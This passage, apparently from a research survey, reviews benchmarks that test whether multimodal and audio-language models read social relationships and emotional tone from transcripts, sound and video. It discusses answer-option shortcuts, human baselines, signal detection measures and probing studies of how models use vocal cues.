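| Model | Social-IQ 2.0, no video | MoMentS, no film | MoMentS, transcript | MoMentS, transcript and frames |
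|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.5% | 36.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| LongVA | 53.4% | 34.9% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 56.2% | 40.1% | 45.6% | 52.0% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 51.4% | 36.3% | 45.4% | 51.8% |

Without the recordings, the models averaged 53% on Social-IQ 2.0 and 37% on MoMentS, where chance is 25% on both. But their average on MoMentS with the transcript and frames was only 48%. About half of their advantage over guessing therefore came from the questions and options:

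(36.8 − 25) ÷ (48.2 − 25) = 0.51

The 37% may also be too low, because these models had no training on MoMentS questions and training greatly affects how well a model exploits a shortcut. On Social-IQ 2.0, untrained models got about 53% from the question and options, while the trained Video-LLaVA got nearly 78%.

These are small models. A larger one, LLaVA-Video-72B, scored 62.1% with the transcript and 67.7% with the frames added. A person who watched 100 of the scenes with sound, starting from the beginning of each film, scored 86%. With one person and 100 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, but the models of the time still clearly scored lower.

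Villa-Cueva and colleagues report that models did not consistently score higher with the sound than with the transcript. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.5% with the sound and 45.8% with the transcript, but MiniCPM-o scored 39.6% with the sound and 47.1% with the transcript. People in Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, by contrast, did better when they heard the words than when they read them. A model that does worse with the sound is probably missing some of the words, so its score does not show how much tone of voice contributes.

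Annotators also marked the questions that depended on particular cues. Adding the frames to the transcript raised scores by 7.9 points on questions marked for body language and 6.5 on those marked for faces or gaze, but also by 3.6 on those marked for speech. If the marks were reliable and the models read faces well, the gap between the visual questions and the speech questions should have been much larger. The models may read faces poorly, or the marks may be unreliable, since a single annotator wrote and marked each question.

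### SIV-Bench and the text on the screen

*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2026) has 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube and 5,455 questions about what people are doing, what they feel, how they are related and what will happen next. To remove easy questions, the team gave three commercial models the videos and a first batch of questions, then dropped every question that all three got right. At least two people then had to agree on the answer to each remaining question. Annotators wrote another 2,359 questions themselves.

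The filter removes easy questions, which are not always the ones with shortcuts. It drops a question that all three models got right, even if they did so by watching carefully, and keeps one that two models got right from the wording if the third got it wrong. Kong and colleagues suggest that the filter also prevents models from answering without the video, but their main results do not include a run without the video.

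The comparison used three versions of the clips: the original, one with the dialogue added as written English text, and one with all on-screen text removed, such as a caption that reads "Buy and Sell". The people in the version without text still speak on the soundtrack.

The differences were small. Averaged over twelve models, adding the dialogue text raised the overall score by 0.6 points and erasing the on-screen text lowered it by 1.6. Removing the sound, tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowered its score by 1.4%, and its score on questions about feelings, intentions and relationships by about 2.4%.

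The most surprising result is that Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score rose only from 58.8% to 59.6% with the added text. The model takes no audio input, so this text was its first access to most of the dialogue. The questions may not depend much on what people say, the model may have had trouble reading text from a limited number of frames, or it may already have been guessing well from the questions and options. Separate runs with no video and with the plain transcript would help tell these explanations apart.

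Pictures can contain shortcuts too. When Kong and colleagues asked how the people in a clip were related, models often relied on the setting, for instance by labelling people in a classroom as a teacher and a student. Such guesses will often be right, so adding the picture will raise a model's score even if the model makes no use of how the people behave. A gain from video is therefore weak evidence that a model has interpreted a facial expression or a gesture.

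### Social Genome and explanations that cite evidence

A seemingly more direct way to find out what evidence a model used is to ask it to explain its answer. Mathur and colleagues' *SOCIAL GENOME*, the collection of human reasoning about one-minute videos, takes its videos and questions from the Social-IQ 2.0 test set, whose answers were not online. The researchers asked models to answer each question, list their reasoning steps and label each step as visual, verbal, vocal or based on outside knowledge.

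Most of the models could not process audio, but Mathur and colleagues found that they still cited voices. LongVA described a woman's dissatisfied face and then mentioned her "tone suggesting frustration", which it had presumably inferred from her expression. The inference may well be right, but a benchmark that counted mentions of tone would credit the model for using audio it never received.

The human explanations may also include cues people did not need, because the annotators knew the right answer while writing. In an earlier trial, however, the researchers found that showing annotators the answer did not change the detail or structure of their explanations.

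The old problem with the answer options still affects the accuracy scores. People got 85.3% and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 74.4%. LLaVA-Video-7B got 62.9% with the videos, while a model of the same name got 56.2% without any videos in Villa-Cueva and colleagues' test, which used another part of Social-IQ 2.0. The questions differed and Mathur and colleagues had removed ambiguous ones, so the 7-point difference is only a rough indication of how much the videos helped.

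Human annotators drew on outside knowledge in 51% of their reasoning steps, so answering without the video is not clearly cheating. Someone who has never seen the clip might guess that a woman who pretends not to hear a man is hurt or annoyed, because that is often why people do it. The same guess from a model shows some knowledge about people, but it doesn't show that the model can detect anything about this particular woman.

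### What a video score needs beside it

A score on a video test means little without the scores that models reach on the same questions with less information. Testing a model on the answer options alone detects habits in how the wrong answers were written. Adding the question detects wrong options that do not fit it, as well as answers that a model can guess from general knowledge. Adding the transcript shows how many questions can be answered from the words, and only the gain beyond that can come from voices, faces or timing. Each of these tests should use the strongest available model, preferably one trained on similar questions. DeSIQ shows why every step is needed. The score from the options alone was 28%, which suggested little bias, but it doubled when the question was added.

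A high score from the options alone always indicates a fault in the test, since the options contain no information about what happened. A high score from the transcript is harder to interpret. The wrong options may be weak, but the empathic accuracy experiments suggest that the words of an ordinary conversation often reveal a good deal about what people think.

If designers delete every question that a text-only model can answer, the test will be harder to pass without the video. But the remaining conversations will be unrepresentative, because people in them rarely say what they mean. As with FriendBench and tests that use silent clips, a low score would not mean that a model misunderstands most conversations.

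The best way to interpret a model's high score on transcripts alone is to give people the same transcripts. If people also do well, the words probably contain the answer. If they do badly, the model may be picking up subtle clues in the dialogue that people miss, but it is more likely using a shortcut. The person who took MoMentS had the pictures and sound, and the people who answered the *SOCIAL GENOME* questions watched the videos, so we can't tell from either human score how much of the answer was in the words.

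## FriendBench, one judgment made from transcript, sound and video

For FriendBench, Girard and colleagues gave people and models the same transcripts, along with the sound and video. The only question about each clip was whether the two people in it had met before.

### How the test works

*Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes the recordings that the clips come from. Meta filmed more than 4,000 hours of conversation between pairs of people in ten US cities, partly to teach animated characters how to move. In about half of the unscripted sessions, the two people already knew each other, usually as friends.

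Every session that Girard and colleagues used opens with an ice-breaker, in which one person asks the other a question like "Would you rather have the ability to fly or be invisible?" and they discuss the answer. The team cut a clip of about 20 seconds from this discussion for each of 96 pairs, 48 acquainted and 48 strangers. Nobody appears in more than one pair. Each of three recording sites supplied equal numbers of acquainted pairs and strangers, so recognising the studio doesn't help a model tell them apart.

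In free conversation, friends mention people they both know and strangers ask each other what they do, so a model could often tell them apart by topic alone. FriendBench addresses this common problem by using the same kind of question for every pair. The label avoids disagreement between observers because it comes from Meta's records of which pairs already knew each other.

Readers can still work out the answer from the words in some transcripts in *friend bench*, the released dataset. In one clip a woman says "we never met any of our great grandparents", so the two are presumably related. In another, a stranger asks "Do you have a good singing voice?", which a friend would probably know. Girard and colleagues estimate that about 70% of readers judged each of these pairs correctly. Other transcripts mislead readers. In one, a stranger says that being invisible would be fun and the other replies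 "Damn right". Only about 21% of readers realised that the two had never met.

### What people and models scored

Girard and colleagues recruited 94 people to read the transcripts, 94 to listen to the sound and 92 to watch the video with sound. Each person judged about 32 clips. The models got almost the same instructions as the people. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
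|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Sound raised the average person's accuracy by 6.5 points over the transcript, and video added another 4.5, in an analysis that allows for differences between raters and between clips. Both gains are statistically significant. Tone of voice may not account for all of the gain from sound, because Agrawal and colleagues made their transcripts with speech-recognition software that leaves out hesitations and false starts. Listeners therefore heard words and half-words that readers did not see.

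The 26 results come from 14 different models made by seven companies, with the same model counted separately for each channel and each reasoning setting. Only Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 took the video test. Only three of the 26 results were individually better than chance, all from Gemini models given sound or video.

GPT-4o mini, a fairly old model, probably got the best transcript score by luck. If nine models all guessed, the best would likely score around 55% to 58%. Models may also have seen the recordings in training, since Meta published them with the relationship labels in 2025. Meta's own model shows no sign of having benefited from this, as it did not do significantly better than chance in any channel.

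### One person or a crowd

On video, the best model scored 66.7%, better than the average person and worse than the majority vote. With only 96 clips, the 95% confidence interval for that score is about 57% to 75%, so neither the model nor the majority vote is clearly ahead.

The majority vote combines the answers of the 25 to 35 people who judged each clip. If 31 people were each right 61% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority would be right about 89% of the time. The actual majority was right 72% of the time, because people tend to misread the same clips. Voting barely helped on transcripts, since individual readers were no better than chance.

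A majority vote is a good measure of how much people can tell from a clip. But most uses of such a model would replace one observer rather than thirty, so the average person is the fairer comparison for those uses. Only one of the 92 people who watched the videos scored higher than the majority vote, so a benchmark that reports only that vote sets a standard almost no individual meets.

Other ways of defining the human score can change it even more. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) had 20 people attempt each problem and used the 80th-percentile score as the "human" result, because many participants made little effort. On a yes-or-no test such as FriendBench, the same rule would count a clip as correct if more than a fifth of people got it right, so "human" accuracy on video would be close to 100%.

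An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found human scores for only 49 of 101 benchmarks for models that take pictures and text. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks and instructions as the models, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. FriendBench follows the advice on instructions well, but its raters were all US nationals living in the United States, and the team excluded people who reported hearing difficulties or an autism diagnosis. People elsewhere may show familiarity differently, or look for different signs of it.

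### Signal detection and the best model's preference for "strangers"

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model on video, correctly labelled 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the acquainted pairs. The crowd correctly labelled 74.5% of the strangers and 70.2% of the acquainted pairs. Their overall accuracy was similar, but the model labelled pairs as strangers far more often.

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge tells two things apart from how readily the judge gives one of the answers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an observer who gathers some amount of evidence and says "yes" whenever it passes a threshold. On FriendBench, "yes" means "acquainted". The hit rate is the share of acquainted pairs that a judge calls acquainted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of strangers that the judge calls acquainted. Two numbers follow from these rates:

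d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) ÷ 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from acquainted pairs and the average evidence from strangers. It is 0 for a judge who can't tell the two groups apart. The criterion, c, is how far the judge's threshold lies from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the judge needs extra evidence before saying "acquainted".

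The model's hit rate is 0.417. It mislabelled 8.3% of the strangers, so its false-alarm rate is 0.083:

d′ = −0.21 − (−1.38) = 1.17

c = −(−0.21 − 1.38) ÷ 2 = 0.80

Girard and colleagues report slightly lower values, 1.12 and 0.77, because they add half a case to each count. This correction keeps z finite even for a model that calls every pair acquainted. The crowd's d′ is 1.16 and its c is 0.06. By these measures, the model separates acquainted pairs from strangers about as well as the crowd does, but it answers "acquainted" much less readily.

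Girard and colleagues write that the strongest models reach their accuracy by favouring "stranger". That is misleading, because half of the pairs are strangers and a model gains nothing by leaning towards either answer. They acknowledge elsewhere that moving the threshold to the middle would raise accuracy. The model with a d′ of 1.12 would then get about 71% right, so favouring "stranger" lowers its accuracy by four or five points.

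On sound, the best model's d′ is 1.21 and the crowd's is 0.68. If neither favored one answer over the other, the model would score about 73% and the crowd 63%. With 48 clips of each kind, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the model judges sound less well than the crowd.

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for acquainted pairs and strangers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) examined how well models tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and the equal-variation assumption failed for every model. In some of those models, one kind of evidence was roughly 1.7 times as spread out as the other. If the evidence from acquainted pairs were that much more spread out than the evidence from strangers, an equivalent measure would give about 0.7 for the best video model and 1.1 for the crowd. An imbalance in the other direction would put the model ahead.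 The crowd's figure changes less because its threshold is near the middle. Researchers could check the assumption on FriendBench with the confidence ratings its models gave.

### Where the preference comes from

The preference for "strangers" varies so much between models that Girard and colleagues doubt it reflects the fact that most pairs of people in the world have never met. Mistral's Voxtral answered "acquainted" for every pair on sound, while Qwen2-Audio answered "strangers" for every pair it judged. Even better evidence comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose preference changed direction with the file format, which a stable belief about how often people know each other would not do. Gemini leaned towards "acquainted" when it had only the sound (c = −0.48) and towards "strangers" when it had the transcript (0.84) or the video (0.77).

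The wording of the prompt may also matter, and Girard and colleagues tried only one. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the same formulas to models' refusals and found that system prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. FriendBench's values of c may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

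Researchers could tell the models that half of the pairs are acquainted, but the models might then overcorrect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and sometimes told them how common each kind was. Most of the models trained as assistants changed their answers by more than that information justified, while the base models they came from changed theirs by less.

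Whether the preference does any harm depends on where someone uses the model. In a place where nine pairs in ten are strangers, the same error rates would make the best video model right 87% of the time and the crowd only 74%:

model: (0.9 × 0.917) + (0.1 × 0.417) ≈ 0.87

crowd: (0.9 × 0.745) + (0.1 × 0.702) ≈ 0.74

But the model would still miss more than half of the acquainted pairs, which would be a serious fault in, for example, a system meant to notice when a care home resident has a visitor they know.

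### Whether the picture helps models

The best model score was 66.7% both with sound alone and with video, while people improved when they could also see the speakers. Girard and colleagues conclude that current models make too little use of visible behaviour. However, the two top scores come from different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 64 of the 96 clips right with sound alone but only 55 with video, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning off, rose from 61 to 64. Muse Spark, with minimal reasoning, fell from 55 to 52.

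Accuracy also reflects little of the change in Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its d′ rose from 0.76 on sound to 1.12 on video, nearly as much as the crowd's, which rose from 0.68 to 1.16. Its accuracy rose by only three points because a bias toward answering "acquainted" on sound became a stronger bias toward "strangers" on video. The model may therefore have gained nearly as much from the picture as people did. With so few clips, its gain and Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss could both be noise, and three models are too few to support a general claim about what models can see.

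The models may also have received only a small fraction of each video's frames. According to Google, Gemini models take one frame per second by default, or about 20 from a FriendBench clip, while Meta filmed at 30 frames per second. If Girard and colleagues used the default, they could test this explanation by raising the frame rate, or by giving people the sound with the same 20 still pictures. They ran the models in July 2026, and Google has since released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can choose which parts of a video to examine more closely.

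### Hard clips and good judges

Some pairs are hard to judge in every channel. Girard and colleagues estimated how easy each pair was for people, and the estimates correlated at .52 between transcripts and sound, .33 between transcripts and video, and .61 between sound and video. Some overlap is inevitable because the recordings include the words and the video includes the sound. Transcript readers scored at chance on average, but the words clearly influenced them, helping with some pairs and misleading them about others. Even with the sound or the video, only about a third of people judged the pair with "Damn right" correctly.

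People and models also tend to find the same pairs hard. Among pairs with the same correct answer, the correlation between human accuracy and the models' average accuracy was .61 on transcripts, .58 on sound and .44 on video. The correlation was weaker for the best single model, at least on transcripts and sound.

Raters also filled in a questionnaire about their own social skills. Their answers did not predict their accuracy on sound (r = .03) or video (r = −.12). The correlation on transcripts was .29, but this is hard to interpret because the average reader did no better than chance.

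These results are weak evidence on whether socially skilled people are better at the task, because 32 clips are too few to measure anyone's ability reliably. Chance would make a person's score vary by about 9 points in either direction, while Girard and colleagues' estimates imply that true ability varies by only about 3 points from person to person. Even a true correlation of .5 between social skill and ability at the task would appear as roughly .15, which would usually go undetected in a study of 92 people.

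### The studio and the missing cue

The setting may have made friends harder to recognise. Agrawal and colleagues describe participants standing in a studio with microphones on their clothes and a moderator watching or listening. Moderators told them to keep their hands free and not to mention personal matters such as their health or religion. Avoiding these topics protects privacy, but it also discourages the kind of remark people make to someone they know. In at least one of the 96 pairs, one person had instructions to become "emotional and overwhelmed by the choice", so that conversation was partly acted.

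The designers deliberately chose an uninformative topic, so the chance-level score on transcripts does not show that words reveal little about relationships in ordinary conversation. The choice does make the gain from sound easier to interpret, because listeners had less to learn from the topic.

Researchers still don't know which cues listeners and viewers noticed. Girard and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that friends laugh together more than strangers do, and that people can judge the quality of a relationship from speech even when the words have been made unintelligible. FriendBench raters most often said they paid attention to rapport and responsiveness, but these reports rarely predicted which raters were accurate. To identify the cues, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by shortening the gaps between turns without changing the voices.

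## Emotion in the voice when words and tone disagree

FriendBench uses a topic that gives few clues to the answer. Tests of emotion can go further and use words that point to the wrong answer. When someone says "Great, thanks for that" in a flat voice, a model that relies on the words will call the speaker grateful, and the mistake shows that it used the words rather than the tone.

### How a model takes in speech

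A system that transcribes speech before interpreting it loses the tone and most other sounds. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) ran simulated phone calls through such a system. The transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds, such as a beeping medical monitor.

An audio-language model usually has three parts. An encoder, often taken from the speech-recognition system Whisper, turns short stretches of sound into lists of numbers, which can represent pitch and loudness as well as speech sounds. A projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them with the written question and produces an answer. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) describes a newer model, Gemma-4 12B, that has no separate encoder and passes slices of the sound wave through a projector straight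 into the language model.

Such a model receives the tone of voice but may still answer from the words alone. Developers often start with a language model trained on text and then adapt it to sound. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) suspected that this leaves models biased towards words, and built the LISTEN benchmark to test this.

### LISTEN

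LISTEN has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the emotion in clips that average 3.5 seconds. In one condition, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones, so only the voice reveals the answer. In another, the words and tone express the same emotion, so a model can answer from either. The conflict condition uses sarcastic lines from television, in which the words suggest one emotion and the delivery another. The last condition uses only wordless sounds, such as laughs and sighs.

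Five models took the test with the transcript, the sound or both, and a sixth took only the written part. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | Neutral words, sound | Neutral words, both | Matched, transcript | Matched, sound | Conflict, sound | Conflict, both | No words, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 15.7 |
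| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 36.6 | 30.7 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.1 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Random guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Always the most common emotion | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

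The neutral sentences are the clearest test of whether a model uses the voice. Most models did better than guessing, but with audio alone they all missed about two thirds of the emotions or more. The recording already contains the words, so a transcript adds no new information. Yet adding one lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 34.0% to 19.8%, which suggests that the neutral text made it more likely to answer "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript.

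The models' higher scores in the conflict condition are misleading, because one emotion is the right answer for 39% of those clips and a model could score 39% by always choosing it. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given both inputs, beat that by more than a fraction of a point. Even this lead could be luck, since the condition has at most 381 questions and the margin of error is about 5 points or more either way.

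Chen, Guo and colleagues use a different baseline, which is the accuracy a model would be expected to get if its answers were shuffled randomly among the clips. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is 23.3%, well below its actual 42.6%. The model was therefore getting some information from the clips, even though giving the same answer every time would have scored nearly as well.

LISTEN's main results don't include a human score, so they don't show how many of these very short clips human listeners would get right.

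### Results on newer models

In *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had people record the same script in three emotions, with wording that fitted all three. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the emotion correctly 44.3% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 27.9%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among the seven labels. The six systems tested answered "neutral" 45% of the time, although only one clip in seven was neutral. Chen, Guo and colleagues found the same bias toward "neutral" in 2025.

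In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) used voice-cloning software to create clips whose tone and words conflicted, such as an angry voice saying "I appreciate that." They asked for separate labels for the tone and the words, so a model could not fail by misunderstanding which one the question was about. Audio-Flamingo 3, the best of the four models, got both labels right for 44% of the clips with an angry voice and positive words, but for no more than 13% of any other conflicting combination. OpenAI's GPT-audio-mini never got both right for a conflicting clip, though it also failed to process 16% of the recordings. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) and *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* likewise found that models mostly follow the words of synthetic speech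 rather than the tone.

Peng, Nuchged and Yao measured how much the voice contributed in a broader set of tasks. They tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original recordings and on synthetic readings of the transcripts. On questions about a recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion or accent, Gemini scored 75.3% with the originals, 27.7 points more than with the synthetic readings. The open models averaged 46.7% with the originals, only 9.8 points more than with the synthetic readings.

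Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly uses more than the words, so the LISTEN results don't mean that all audio-language models just transcribe. But the questions also cover background sounds and the number of speakers, and a model could do well on those and poorly on emotion. A model can also react too strongly to sound. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of the clips that contained no pain.

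### Three ways to miss a tone of voice

A wrong answer does not show where the model went wrong. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. The cue may never reach the language model. The language model may receive the cue but misread it, for instance by representing a sad voice as neutral. Or it may represent the cue correctly and still give an answer that doesn't match it, in which case a better encoder would not help.

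To tell these apart, Peng and Nuchged used matched-word recordings, in which people say the same sentence in different ways, so the transcript doesn't help. In one collection, 72 speakers read three short sentences, such as "He is on the lilo," as statements and as questions. In the other two, CREMA-D and VESUS, actors read neutral sentences in a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice. Peng and Nuchged tested four open models on the three collections. They excluded one combination of model and task because the model had trained on the recordings, which left 11.

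Peng and Nuchged first checked whether the cue reached the language model. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a model's internal numbers. If a probe can identify the emotion from the projector's output, that output still contains the cue. Even an untrained network preserves some of the sound, so they compared each result with that of a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

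In three of the models, the probe identified 69% to 92% of the emotions in these two collections, about 30 percentage points more than with random weights. In the fourth, Phi-4-multimodal, the probe did no better than with random weights, so the cue had largely disappeared. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) also found that the encoders of all the models it examined represented vocal information strongly, and that the models differed in how they later used that information.

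The probe's results for questions and statements, 71% to 81%, are less convincing. Speakers worded one of the three sentences differently in each form, saying "We live in Ealing" as a statement and "You live in Ealing?" as a question. A probe that picked up only this difference would get that third of the clips right and half of the rest by chance, or about 67% overall.

Next, Peng and Nuchged checked whether the language model represented the right category. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and the last step converts its internal state into a score for each word it might say next. They used the logit lens, which applies this step to earlier layers. If the state at a layer usually gives "question" a higher relative score for questions than for statements, the cue can be read from that layer. They measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen question outscores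 a randomly chosen statement, which is 0.5 for an uninformative state and 1 for one that separates them perfectly.

The cue was readable in 8 of the 11 combinations, with values between 0.81 and 1. Two of the other three were Phi-4-multimodal's emotion tasks, where the cue had already disappeared. The third was Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS, which Peng and Nuchged count as a partial misreading.

### How much of the cue reaches the answer

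The last step compares a model's scores under three conditions. It gets only the transcript, or the recording, or the transcript with the cue stated in words, such as "The speaker says (with sadness)". The formula is:

recovery = (audio − transcript only) ÷ (transcript with stated cue − transcript only)

To take an invented example, suppose a model identifies 20% of the emotions from the transcript, 50% from the recording and 95% when the cue is stated:

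(50 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20) = 0.40

The recording gave the model 40% of the improvement that a written description of the tone would have given it. The actual results were:

| | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio-Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | excluded | 59% |

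The cue was readable inside the model in 8 of the 11 combinations. In 7 of those 8, the model scored much lower when given the recording than when given the stated cue. The exception was Audio-Flamingo 3 on CREMA-D, at 92%. Peng and Nuchged conclude that the most common problem is that the model represents the cue but doesn't use it.

The stated cue is a very demanding standard because it more or less gives the model the answer, while real voices are often ambiguous. In the invented example, a listener who identified 65% of the emotions would have a recovery of only 60%. A low recovery alone therefore does not show that a model is neglecting something, so the evidence from inside the model matters.

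That evidence is also incomplete, because the logit-lens measure shows whether questions score higher than statements, but not whether the model's threshold is in the right place. DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal states separated the two perfectly, yet it answered "statement" for every recording. This resembles Gemini 3.5 Flash's bias against answering "acquainted" on FriendBench. On the question task, Peng and Nuchged counted only how many questions a model recognised, so a bias towards "statement" would by itself lower the score. Some of what they call underuse may therefore come from a badly placed threshold.

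Four of the seven cases come from the question task. In three of those four, the internal states contained less than half of the information needed to tell questions from statements, according to a second measure with wide margins of error. The evidence for emotion therefore comes mainly from the other three cases: Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, and Audio-Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on VESUS.

### Changing the model's internal state

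A cue can be readable without influencing the answer. To test for influence, Peng and Nuchged calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for, say, angry and neutral recordings. They added a multiple of that difference to the state just before the model answered. Without this change, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 37% of the angry CREMA-D recordings when choosing between "angry" and "neutral". Adding twice the difference raised this to 100%.

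They also replaced the model's internal state for one recording with its state for another that had the same words but the opposite tone. The model's preferences shifted towards the second recording's tone in every combination they tested, so the internal state affects the answer.

These experiments do not show that a model could use the cue correctly if it gave it more weight. Adding enough of the "angry" difference also made models call some neutral recordings angry, and a model that always answered "angry" would recognise all the angry ones. The researchers chose the direction of the push, which a model in normal use would have to determine on its own.

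Training provides better evidence because it can improve answers in every category at once. Peng, Nuchged and Yao trained small additions to some of Qwen2.5-Omni's layers on about 104,000 examples. The model's accuracy on questions about patterns within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 75.4%. Its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 69.5% on questions about the recording as a whole and barely changed on questions about the words.

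After training, Qwen2.5-Omni's answers improved by an average of 27 points across the 11 probed tasks, while the accuracy of a probe on its last layer improved by only 11. This suggests that much of the gain came from better use of information the model already had. The training covered the same question formats as the tests, so some of the gain may also come from learning how to answer those formats.

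The answer format can also affect results. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave models recordings with written text that contradicted the voice, for example by calling a female speaker male. The models followed the text 78% of the time. In one model, blocking the text's influence on the middle layers lowered that rate from 100% to 38% when the model answered in its own words, but they found no such effect in multiple-choice answers. A multiple-choice benchmark could therefore miss a fix that works in conversation.

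### Recognising an emotion and acting on it

A model may also fail to act on an emotion it can name correctly. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, had voice systems play an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call. The caller was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two Qwen3.5 Omni systems each ended the call in all five attempts. When the researchers asked directly whether the caller sounded distressed, three of the four systems reported distress far more often for the crying voice than for a calm one.

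This is only one scenario, but Mangla found a similar pattern in tests of 28 voice systems on 183 scenarios. For the four leading systems, recognising every cue would have raised the average score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while always choosing the right action would have raised it by 0.28. Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly on 40% of the emotional calls for which its instructions did not say what to do. It acted correctly on 83% when given a written description of the caller's tone and the relevant rule. So part of the problem is that a system's instructions may not say how it should act differently when a caller sounds frightened or tearful.

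### Acted and natural speech

Matched-word recordings nearly always require actors, since people rarely say the same sentence in five different moods. For CREMA-D, 91 actors each read the same 12 sentences. This controls the words well, but actors tend to exaggerate. A model that misses acted anger will probably miss quieter anger too, but one that recognises acted anger may still miss it in a colleague who is trying to stay polite.

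The labels are also a problem, because they record the emotion the actor was supposed to express. Chen, Ho and colleagues had three people listen to 150 of their synthetic clips, which imitate CREMA-D's actors. The majority opinion matched the intended emotion in only 64.6% of clips, so a model that always agreed with the majority would have been marked wrong on about a third of them. The figure is rough, since two of the three listeners also co-wrote the study.

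After training on similar clips, three models identified the intended tone 75% to 78% of the time. They may have become better than the listeners at recognising emotion, but they may also have learned how these actors and this software produce each tone. Most of the improvement did not carry over to LISTEN recordings from other sources, where one model improved by 5.5 points, another improved by 1.3, and the third got worse by 3.5.

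Debaupte and colleagues avoided some doubtful labels by keeping only clips in which a reviewer agreed the speaker had expressed the right emotion. That also removes the ambiguous voices that make ordinary conversation difficult. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that models did better when they could compare a recording with a reference than when they had to label it without one. A model that hears one short clip lacks the reference that people have when they know the speaker.

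Natural speech avoids the exaggeration but makes it hard to separate the words from the tone, because the two usually agree and annotators often give the whole utterance a single label. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, looked for existing mismatches in natural speech. They scored the words with a dictionary of emotional ratings and the voice with a separate model, then measured the gap between the two scores.

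OpenAI's GPT-audio made more errors when the mismatch between words and tone was larger, whether in scripted sentences, dialogue from *Friends* or unscripted online monologues. An increase of one standard deviation in the mismatch raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25%. This effect is modest, since a 15% rise in the odds would raise a 40% error rate to about 43%. The other models showed no clear effect on the *Friends* dialogue or the monologues.

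Jing and Laban attribute the extra errors to the difficulty of combining conflicting channels. But for the unscripted monologues, GPT-audio made about as many extra errors when given only the transcript, so those utterances may have been hard to classify in any form.

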